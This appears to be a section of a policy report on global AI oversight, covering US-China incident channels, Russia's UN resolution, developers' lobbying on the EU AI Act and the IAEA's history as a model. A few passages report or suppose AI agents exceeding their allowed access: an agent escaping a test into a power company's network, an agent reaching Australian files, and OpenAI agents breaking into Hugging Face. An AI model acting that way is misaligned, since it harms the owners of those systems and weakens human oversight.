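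China's statements at the UN give access and development at least as much weight as safety. A Chinese-led organisation that followed those priorities by training officials and sharing open models would be useful to countries that lack both, and it would leave the testing of frontier models to others. It could also help a wider institution, because governments with trained staff would be better able to use the wider institution's findings. But Fu Cong's warning about fragmented standards applies to a Chinese-led group as much as to a Western one. If the organisation wrote its own safety tests, a model might pass them and fail another group's, and governments would have no common answer about whether the model was safe.

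The United States has also preferred smaller groups. Digital Watch reports that in September 2025 the US wanted to work with like-minded nations instead of placing AI under a central authority. At their June 2026 summit, G7 leaders discussed a similar idea, the "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. Their AI talks also covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing incident reports. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions, according to Tanner and colleagues, who do not list China among the partners.

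A scheme based on trust in Washington would almost certainly exclude China, since it appeals to the United States partly because partners would rely on American technology. Fu told the Council that he rejected any "us-versus-them clique" in technology and attempts to make other countries choose American technology over China's. The American answer is that a government has no duty to share its most dangerous tools with a competitor. That concern is more than a pretext, because AI models can find flaws in software.

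The scheme governs who may use the models, so it would not do the job of an oversight institution, but it could reduce demand for one. A country that depends on the United States for access has a reason not to join a campaign that the United States opposes, and it may decide that early access protects it better than years of negotiation would. But partners who tested the same models and exchanged incident reports would develop methods that a wider body could adopt, though only if the United States let them share the results with outsiders.

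### Russia's resolution

In November Russia took a different route, through the General Assembly. The Assembly's economic and financial committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it. The 13-point text excludes military uses and calls for wider access to AI in developing countries. It also says that a few companies and states must not monopolise the technology, and that human rights must be protected throughout an AI system's life, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December.

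Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, said that Western states had tried to stop the resolution and were using their votes to postpone important decisions. This is the sponsor's account of his opponents' motives. CNews reports that technology exchange and development assistance met particular resistance. A government that does not oppose international safety rules may still oppose a duty to transfer technology because it wants to protect its companies or keep sensitive systems away from hostile states.

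The vote also weakens Russia's case for consensus. In September Repkin had asked for consensus in talks on AI and security, but two months later his government accepted the adoption of its own text, on civilian AI, over the objections of 57 countries. The subjects differ, but in both cases Russia favoured a procedure that suited its interests.

Supporters of an oversight institution have reason to worry about the Assembly. Only two countries voted against the UN panel's members in February, but Russia's text, which included access to technology as a central demand, split the membership. Norway and Finland tried to anticipate this problem by saying that oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. To keep developing countries' support, they will probably have to say who would provide the expertise and evaluation promised to every region in the call.

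### The channel between Washington and Beijing

While the Council debated a global approach, the United States and China were preparing their own agreement. Senior officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety. Before their leaders' summit, the two governments discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

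The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

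A notification channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might suspect an attack by the US government. US officials could use the channel to explain promptly what had happened and how to stop the agent. Because neither side would need access to the other's models, the channel is much easier to accept than inspection. But the warning would only be useful if the sender knew about the incident and reported it honestly.

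The agreement shows that the American objection to global governance does not rule out a direct arrangement with the country's main competitor, and that rivalry alone does not prevent cooperation on incidents. If the two governments developed a shared definition and reporting form, a wider institution could adopt them and start with the support of the two states it most needs. But the two governments might also decide that the channel gives them all the coordination they want. Australia, whose files an American agent reached in June, would then still depend on Washington or the developer to tell it about the next incident.

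## What AI developers request in public and lobby for in private

Several of the companies that an international institution would oversee have asked for international rules. Critics say developers call for global oversight, which would take years to build, while lobbying against laws that would bind them sooner. The best evidence on this charge comes from lobbying over the EU's AI Act, because journalists and campaigners used freedom of information requests to find out what companies had told officials.

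### OpenAI's proposals from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI made its most demanding request in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. Tracking computing and energy use would help the authority find these projects. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow.

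Under this plan OpenAI would have lost the final say over releasing its most advanced future systems but kept control of the products it was already selling. The founders thought existing systems carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. They wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold, but did not say where the threshold should lie. No treaty talks on such an agency were under way, so the request committed the company to very little.

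OpenAI asked for less from an international body in 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman wrote in the Financial Times in July calling for a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse risks and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman wrote that it could check the developers and the commercial pressure to race.

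OpenAI then gave more detail in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which it published on 21 September, the same day as the Norwegian and Finnish call. It asked the United States to lead work on common ways of measuring capabilities, judging risks and reporting incidents. National governments would decide whether and how to put the standards into law, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). OpenAI said it did not intend the framework as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release checks or model approval. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards would not "automatically" create such requirements, which would leave governments free to add them.

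The September standards therefore cannot restrict deployment, the power that made the 2023 agency so demanding. OpenAI now looks to national law for compulsory rules. Less than two weeks earlier, it had asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* justifies this by arguing that the United States needs a strong national foundation before it can lead on international standards.

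The Trump administration's rejection of global governance may also explain the change. American leadership and national adoption are more likely to win support in Washington than a global inspectorate. They would also be less burdensome for OpenAI, and the proposals don't show which consideration mattered more.

OpenAI has since returned to the idea of limiting AI itself. Altman and Brockman argue for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *AI policy window* also promises that the company will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Such limits could cost OpenAI far more than shared tests would, but they would bind the company only if someone else could enforce them.

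### What three executives asked the Security Council to do

Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. The Korea Times (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, he asked for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new threats. He also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe.

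Amodei asked for more, because he wanted states to be able to check whether others kept their promises. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with evaluation and verification systems and common tests for misuse and loss of control. FinanzNachrichten's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) also reports his proposals for the weapons ban and the common tests. Anthropic would give up almost nothing under a ban on biological weapons work, but it would have to give up some secrecy for verification, since outsiders cannot confirm what a model can do without examining it.

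Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an AI agent did. These logs would have helped Hugging Face understand the July attack on its systems. The requirement would fall mainly on companies that build and run agents. Delangue also asked for wider use of open-source AI, which fits Hugging Face's business of hosting open models. Hugging Face would give up less than OpenAI or Anthropic, though that does not make either proposal a bad one.

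Earlier that month, Amodei had called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they backed the idea but did not help work out the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe (The Journal, *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*).

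The table compares the main requests. The last column is an assessment of what each would cost the company that made it.

| Request | Who would decide | What would bind | What the company would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agency, May 2023 | An international authority | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment above a threshold | The final say over its strongest future systems |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | A US-led group of governments, experts and others | Rules that members must follow to get access | Some freedom to choose its customers |
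| OpenAI's standards, September 2026 | Technical bodies write them; each government decides whether to adopt them | Nothing until a government puts them into law | Information about capabilities and incidents |
| Amodei's requests to the Council, September 2026 | States, by agreement | Bans on specific misuse, with ways to verify commitments | Some secrecy about its models |
| Amodei's call to pace development, September 2026 | Developers at first, with independent evaluators | Nothing until states or companies agree on terms | Speed |

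Companies can rewrite their voluntary promises to slow down. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, published an assessment by seven outside reviewers. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The panel included prominent advocates of tighter control, which could affect its grades more than its account of what the companies changed.

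Google DeepMind has asked for a large industry role in setting safety rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that the company and Anthropic argued in September 2026 that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could keep up with cybersecurity risks and prevent a race to the bottom. Under that approach, developers would help write the standards that governments apply to them.

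### What OpenAI asked the EU to change

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems and include requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme easily, because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants. In 2022, EU legislators were considering whether to treat such models as high-risk regardless of how they were used.

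OpenAI opposed classifying general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default in E.U. regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) cites documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission. The Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting in Brussels notes that three OpenAI employees were worried about this classification. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, in which it wrote of ChatGPT's precursor, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system."

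The table compares OpenAI's requests with the text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, which was Parliament's position for the final negotiations and not yet law.

| OpenAI's request | What followed in the Parliament's text |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No such default, but a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data |
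| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work | The amendment was absent |
| Leave out minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review | An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions or do not materially affect them |
| Let companies update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first | Perrigo reports no result |

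Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, concluded, "They got what they asked for." The documents show what OpenAI requested, and several changes in the Parliament's text match those requests, but this does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, and legislators may simply have found the argument persuasive. OpenAI said policymakers had requested its comments, and a spokesperson told TIME that the company supported the separate category for foundation models.

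Some of the requests were reasonable. If officials had to assess every update, a developer might have to leave a known safety flaw in place while it waited. Drafting a job description is also much less serious than deciding whom to hire. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made the better criticism that OpenAI described its own safety measures as industry-leading but objected when anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum.

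The white paper is consistent with the proposal for a global agency that followed eight months later. In both, OpenAI wanted to spare existing products from the strictest rules, and in 2023 it reserved international inspection for much more powerful systems. This position also postponed the heaviest duties, by which time the company would have had many more chances to influence them.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's public statements in May 2023 were hard to reconcile. He told Congress that he wanted a government agency that could license the most powerful AI systems and revoke those licences. The same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He later withdrew the warning.

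### Google, Meta and the lobbying figures

The Future of Life Institute has compiled a table of each company's lobbying from press reports and published documents. According to the table, Google DeepMind argued in 2022 and 2023 against classifying general-purpose models as high-risk, saying the duties would hinder innovation and should fall on those further down the supply chain. Meta opposed strict duties for general-purpose models and wanted exemptions for open-source systems. The institute found no public information about Anthropic's position on the Act, but this does not rule out lobbying by Anthropic.

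The table also states that OpenAI tried to delay transparency requirements and limit its liability. Perrigo's article, which the institute cites for its OpenAI entry, reports neither, so the evidence for these two claims is weaker.

The argument about the supply chain has some merit. A firm that builds a tool for grading exams knows that the tool could affect a pupil's future, while the developer of the underlying model may not. But if the model marks down essays by pupils who write in a second language, the firm may be unable to find the cause in the training data or correct it. If every duty fell on the firm, the developer would not have to help fix the problem, even though it has the most control over it.

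Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, produced the most widely quoted figures. Bram Vranken, one of its researchers, reports in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) that 66 per cent of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament held in 2023, up to November, were with corporate interests, compared with 56 per cent in 2019–22. For high-level Commission officials, the industry's share in 2023 was 86 per cent.

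These percentages measure access, not what anyone requested or whether an official agreed. "Corporate interests" is also a much wider category than frontier developers, and Vranken does not explain how the group classified the meetings. The figures still matter because an official who hears mostly from industry will know the industry's difficulties with a rule better than anyone else's.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, which also drew on documents the group obtained, accused American technology companies of lobbying through covert groups and industry-funded experts. The report said the companies had reduced safety obligations and secured exemptions for some of their products. As with OpenAI's white paper, the records of meetings are better evidence of the lobbying than of its effect.

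### Mistral and the three governments

The last dispute over the Act's rules for foundation models involved European companies as well as American ones. Mistral AI, a French developer, opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O in charge of its EU relations. O had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, and according to Vranken, President Macron listened to him. O helped initiate an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Vranken writes that Aleph Alpha, a German developer, put similar pressure on its government.

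French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October. Afterwards Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, asked for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". In November the three governments opposed legal duties for foundation models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. The Parliament wanted such duties, and the disagreement delayed the final negotiations.

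Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* calls the governments' change of position "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". The meetings, O's role and the timing make some influence likely. But France and Germany also had their own reasons to protect the few European companies that might compete with OpenAI and Google. The French government already wanted a national champion, so Mistral did not need to deceive it. Italy's support is harder to explain through Mistral or Aleph Alpha, since neither is Italian.

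The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

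OpenAI and Google had still avoided the high-risk label for all their general-purpose models. By the test set out earlier, this looks more like compromise than dilution, because regulators can still impose safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Corporate Europe Observatory had a stronger complaint about another part of the Act. By December 2023, negotiators had agreed to let companies assess for themselves whether a system was high-risk, giving them the first say over whether the strictest rules apply.

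### The code of practice and the delay

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they meet the Act's mandatory duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

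OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all tried to soften the Act, but once it was law they signed the code, which sets out a detailed method of complying with it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' charge, though the companies may have signed because it was easier than proving compliance another way, or because the changes had made the rules tolerable. Meta, which still has to comply with the Act, publicly refused to sign the code and gave its reasons, so it cannot easily be accused of hypocrisy over it.

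In July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models. It mainly helps companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as recruitment. Some developers had wanted lighter rules, but that does not show that they brought about the delay.

### American laws, and the missing evidence on global bodies

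Developers have also opposed binding rules in the United States, often openly. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models. Anthropic asked for changes that softened the bill, and Amodei then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk publicly supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Anthropic opposed this because it could weaken oversight.

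In a June 2026 blueprint for national rules, OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks", according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. The blueprint would have taken some authority from states, but its federal evaluator could not have blocked a model's deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

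None of these documents shows a developer lobbying against a proposed global body. Perrigo, Corporate Europe Observatory and the Future of Life Institute all dealt with EU or American law. This is weak evidence that no such lobbying took place, because they were not looking for it and companies can lobby governments without leaving a public record. In the closest case, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Meta, asked negotiators in 2025 for flexible terms for the UN scientific panel, but did not ask them to abandon it.

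Some critics say the companies have done too little at the UN. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the panel and the Dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies call for international action but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. However, Microsoft and Meta took part in the Dialogue's launch in 2025, and people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined an AI commission of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, in July 2026. Companies that stay away can leave an institution without expertise or data, but their absence is neither obstruction nor dilution under the definitions used here.

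### Explanations that do not require bad faith

A developer may support strict rules but object to having many different versions of them. OpenAI argues that differing national rules could fragment evaluation and reporting and make cross-border risks harder to manage, according to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*. If every country required its own test, skilled staff might spend months repeating similar work.

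Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, is suspicious of this argument. In his talk *The White House AI Action Plan*, he called complaints about a fragmented regulatory environment "code" for stopping states from making their own laws. He also accused companies of exaggerating the danger that any regulation would mean surrender to China, though he thought they were acting as one would expect given their duty to shareholders. The common rule a company proposes instead is partial evidence of whether its complaint about fragmentation is sincere. OpenAI's June blueprint gives some support to Brakel's suspicion, but its September request for mandatory evaluation before deployment is evidence against it.

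Trade secrets are another legitimate concern. A full agent trace could reveal how a developer instructs its agents, which tools they use and what a customer asked them to do. Rules can limit this risk by restricting who sees the records. But this concern explains little of OpenAI's lobbying in Europe. According to Perrigo, the company mainly argued that risk depends on how people use a model.

Some of the apparent hypocrisy also comes from treating the industry as one actor. Anthropic's Amodei requested verification and Meta refused to sign the code, but we can't judge either company's sincerity by what the other did. Mistral, which publishes models that customers can run and modify themselves, had different interests from both. It told Axios that allowing a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk.

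Companies may also have changed their minds. OpenAI's request to Congress came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, and such an accident could persuade executives that voluntary safeguards were not enough. OpenAI could also have had commercial reasons for the request. In June it had said it would follow President Trump's voluntary scheme for reviewing models (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The government then asked to approve access to GPT-5.6 one customer at a time during its preview. Altman wrote in an internal memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*). OpenAI might prefer even a strict law to unpredictable case-by-case decisions.

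A company's requests to legislators are easier to judge when they could hurt its interests. OpenAI and Anthropic called for countries to cooperate on testing. Within days, they reportedly raised no objection when the White House asked them to withhold new models from Britain's testers, though they had strong reasons not to defy their own government.

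## Nuclear energy: from the failed Baruch Plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency

OpenAI's founders and Norway's prime minister have cited the IAEA as a model for overseeing AI. Governments founded it in 1957, eleven years after the United States proposed a far more powerful nuclear authority that was never created. The early IAEA could inspect very little, but it gained wider powers over the next forty years. Its history therefore bears on whether states can accept a weak institution now and strengthen it later.

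### The American plan and the Soviet reply

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN set up a commission to find ways to control nuclear energy. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection would not be enough if governments ran their own nuclear plants. Most steps in producing nuclear energy are also steps in making a bomb. The UN commission's scientists confirmed this in autumn 1946, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress. An inspector at a national enrichment plant would therefore have to guess what the government intended to do with it. If only an international authority could own such plants, any national plant would be a violation.

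Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. The authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and license and inspect the rest. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied more on openness than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added penalties for violations such as possessing a bomb, and no country would be able to veto them in the Security Council, because a great power could otherwise block its own punishment.

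The plan would have taken effect in stages. One of the authority's first tasks would have been to survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. The United States would have handed over its information and plants gradually, and destroyed its bombs only once the authority was working effectively. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States was still the only country with nuclear weapons.

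Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Controls would follow, but he said little about their form and insisted on keeping the veto. Under his plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

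At the end of December, the commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority couldn't impose the plan on the Soviet Union, and the Security Council sent the matter back for more talks.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered a system of reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes. The United States and its allies rejected the offer as inadequate. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) compares the offer to the system most countries accepted two decades later, except that the Soviet version would also have covered the two superpowers. Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and then worked for the agency, which published his book. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports, and the talks ended in 1949, the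 year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

### Whether the American terms were meant to be refused

Some evidence suggests that Washington didn't want an agreement. In the summer of 1946, Congress banned the exchange of information on industrial nuclear energy until effective safeguards existed, which made early concessions almost impossible. That October, a member of Baruch's own delegation suggested that the United States and its allies acquire so much of the world's uranium that other countries would have to accept their terms. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to catch up, and anyone who believed him had little reason to hurry toward an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of reaching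 one.

But the central demand for international ownership came from a report whose technical advisers wanted international control to succeed. Baruch called his proposal a basis for discussion, and his clause on the veto dealt with a real weakness in enforcement. Wu blames poor judgement more than bad faith, since the Americans relied too heavily on a technical plan and gave too little thought to what Moscow needed.

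Stalin had strong reasons to refuse even a sincere offer. He had ordered a full-scale bomb programme within days of Hiroshima, and the West would probably have led the new authority. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They also find that Americans supported international control for different reasons, some of them cynical. The evidence suggests that the US government kept to its terms after it had stopped expecting agreement, rather than designing them to fail. The Soviet veto was obstruction under this report's definitions, but the American refusal of the 1947 Soviet offer also helped prevent any inspection system from starting.

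### A weaker agency

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. Fischer explains in *Looking back* that Eisenhower hoped this would gradually reduce American and Soviet stocks until neither side could launch a surprise knock-out attack. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also warned that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. An American official later recalled that the best answer the Americans had was that "ways could be found" to prevent this.

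In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet help. It drafted a statute with seven other countries, and in July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. The threat of exclusion may have helped, but relations had also improved since Stalin's death, and the new agency would demand much less than the Baruch Plan had, since states would keep their nuclear weapons and plants. At Soviet request, the statute also sent security questions to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

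The 81 states at the final conference approved the statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The only legal duty that came with membership was to pay a share of the costs. The statute gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" connected with safeguarded items, and the right to examine plant designs and demand operating records. But these rights applied only where a state received help through the agency or asked for inspection.

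### India's case against unequal inspection

Safeguards were attached to assistance, so they would apply mainly to countries that needed help. A country with an advanced nuclear industry could develop both power stations and bombs without admitting inspectors. According to *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, many developing countries argued that the agency must not deepen global inequality or institutionalise "atomic colonialism".

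India, whose delegation included the physicist Homi Bhabha, had specific objections to the draft:

- Safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries with their own deposits, because they could fuel reactors without importing anything that brought inspectors with it.
- Safeguards would follow the material from one use to the next, including plutonium made in a reactor and any fuel made from that plutonium. A country that accepted help at the start of its programme might never be free of inspection.
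- The agency could demand custody of plutonium that a country did not immediately need. Its governing board, which Bhabha described as "23 gentlemen in Vienna", could then dominate the countries it was supposed to help.

India, with some support from the Soviet Union, wanted to postpone the issue of safeguards and settle them case by case as the agency made agreements. France also opposed safeguards on natural uranium. Fischer attributes the French position to resentment of American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb. The United States, Britain and Canada defeated most of these attempts, but India won a phrase limiting the agency to safeguards "relevant to the project or arrangement". France and Switzerland worked out a compromise on plutonium.

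India was right that the system treated countries unequally, but the freedom it defended on grounds of equality also made building a bomb easier. India planned to use natural uranium in its CIRUS reactor, which later produced the plutonium for its first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974. Two IAEA inspectors were in India that day, and one of them learned of the test from the newspapers, according to Reyes's (2024) book review, *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*.

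### The exemptions of the nuclear powers and their allies

The IAEA's statute did not require the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain to admit inspectors. In 1958 the United States also helped to exclude the agency from most of Western Europe by agreeing that Euratom, the new nuclear organisation of six West European countries, would carry out its own checks on American material and equipment. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to President Eisenhower. The US representative on the agency's board warned that without a compromise the IAEA might as well be considered "finished".

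The State Department backed Euratom, a rival to the IAEA, mainly because it wanted strong West European institutions that would tie West Germany to its neighbours. Euratom also had a working inspection system when the IAEA had none. But this weakened the IAEA, even though the United States was its main sponsor. The Soviet Union distrusted West Germany more than any other country and now had little reason to support an agency whose inspectors could not go there, so it sided with India and other critics.

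### How inspectors gained access

| Step | What inspectors could check | What remained out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of 1961 | Small reactors under an agreement with the agency | Larger reactors; inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, and the state could reject them individually |
| Extensions of 1964–68 | Reactors of any size, then plants that reprocess or make fuel | Plants outside an agreement |
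| Model agreement of 1971 | All nuclear material in peaceful use in a treaty member without nuclear weapons | In practice, anything the state had not declared |
| Board decisions after 1991 | Plant designs at an earlier stage, and undeclared places through special inspections | Places to which a state refused access, as North Korea did in 1993 |
| Additional Protocol of 1997 | Related research, uranium mines, equipment workshops and other buildings on nuclear sites | States that had not accepted the protocol |

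The agency's early progress on safeguards depended on countries that volunteered for them. In 1958 its board voted 17 to 6 against India's proposal to postpone setting up a safeguards division. Canada and Japan then broke the deadlock by asking the agency to apply safeguards to a Japanese research reactor and its Canadian uranium. The first inspection took place in Norway in 1962.

In June 1963 the Soviet Union began to support stronger safeguards. Its delegate told the IAEA's startled board that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the main cause was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Relations with Washington had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow may have regretted helping China towards a bomb. The United States began to require IAEA inspection in new and amended supply agreements with countries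 outside Euratom. All its partners except Japan objected at first, but they needed American nuclear supplies. By June 1970 the board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect that year, extended inspection to whole national programmes. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept inspection, though they later offered some civilian plants for it. The IAEA didn't need a new statute for this. In 1956 Thailand, apparently at American prompting, had proposed a clause letting the agency inspect any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Some delegates thought the clause naive because they could not imagine a government requesting its own inspection, but it became a legal basis for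 safeguards under the treaty.

The 1971 model agreement covered more material than earlier ones but restricted what inspectors could do on routine visits. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were exempt, pressed for tougher inspection of everyone else. Euratom's members insisted that safeguards apply to nuclear material rather than equipment, and that routine access be limited to agreed "strategic points". The agency could request a special inspection beyond those points, but before 1991 it didn't use this power to search for undeclared sites.

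Iraq took advantage of this weakness. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared, but it also built a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the research centre they were visiting. Even a perfect count of the declared material would not have revealed the programme. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they uncovered it.

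The Additional Protocol was meant to reveal activities of this kind elsewhere. Under the 1971 agreement, routine inspectors had no reason to visit a workshop that made parts for uranium centrifuges but held no uranium. Under the protocol, the government must declare the workshop, and inspectors can ask to visit it, usually with 24 hours' notice. On a site they are already inspecting, they can ask to enter another building with as little as two hours' notice. If the government says the building is a warehouse, they can check by testing swabs from its surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. But the protocol binds only states that accept it, and the nuclear powers' versions leave out their military activities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examines the agency as a model for AI, notes that this wider access still depends on negotiated consent.

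### The argument for starting weak

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses this history to argue that an AI agency could begin with limited duties and gain more over time. The IAEA did grow this way, and even a weak agency achieved more than the Baruch Plan, which never led to an inspection. But the 1947 Soviet offer was a middle option between the two, and the talks ended without testing how much inspection Moscow would have allowed.

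The agency's growth depended on events its founders could not have counted on. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to safeguards, suppliers pressed customers who depended on them to accept safeguards, and Iraq's hidden weapons programme was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries limited the agency's role when things went well and expanded it when they went badly. This growth took forty years, during which France, China and India tested nuclear devices.

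The problem of how to punish violators, which Baruch raised in 1946, also remains. The IAEA can report a violation but cannot act against it directly, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). It passes the evidence to its members and the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

Researchers disagree about how far the precedent applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds considerable criticism of an "IAEA for AI", and reports that AI governance may instead develop through several overlapping institutions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that such an agency might copy the IAEA's form without an equally firm basis for checking what states do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that developing frontier AI takes costly equipment and large amounts of energy,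 even if the finished model is only software.

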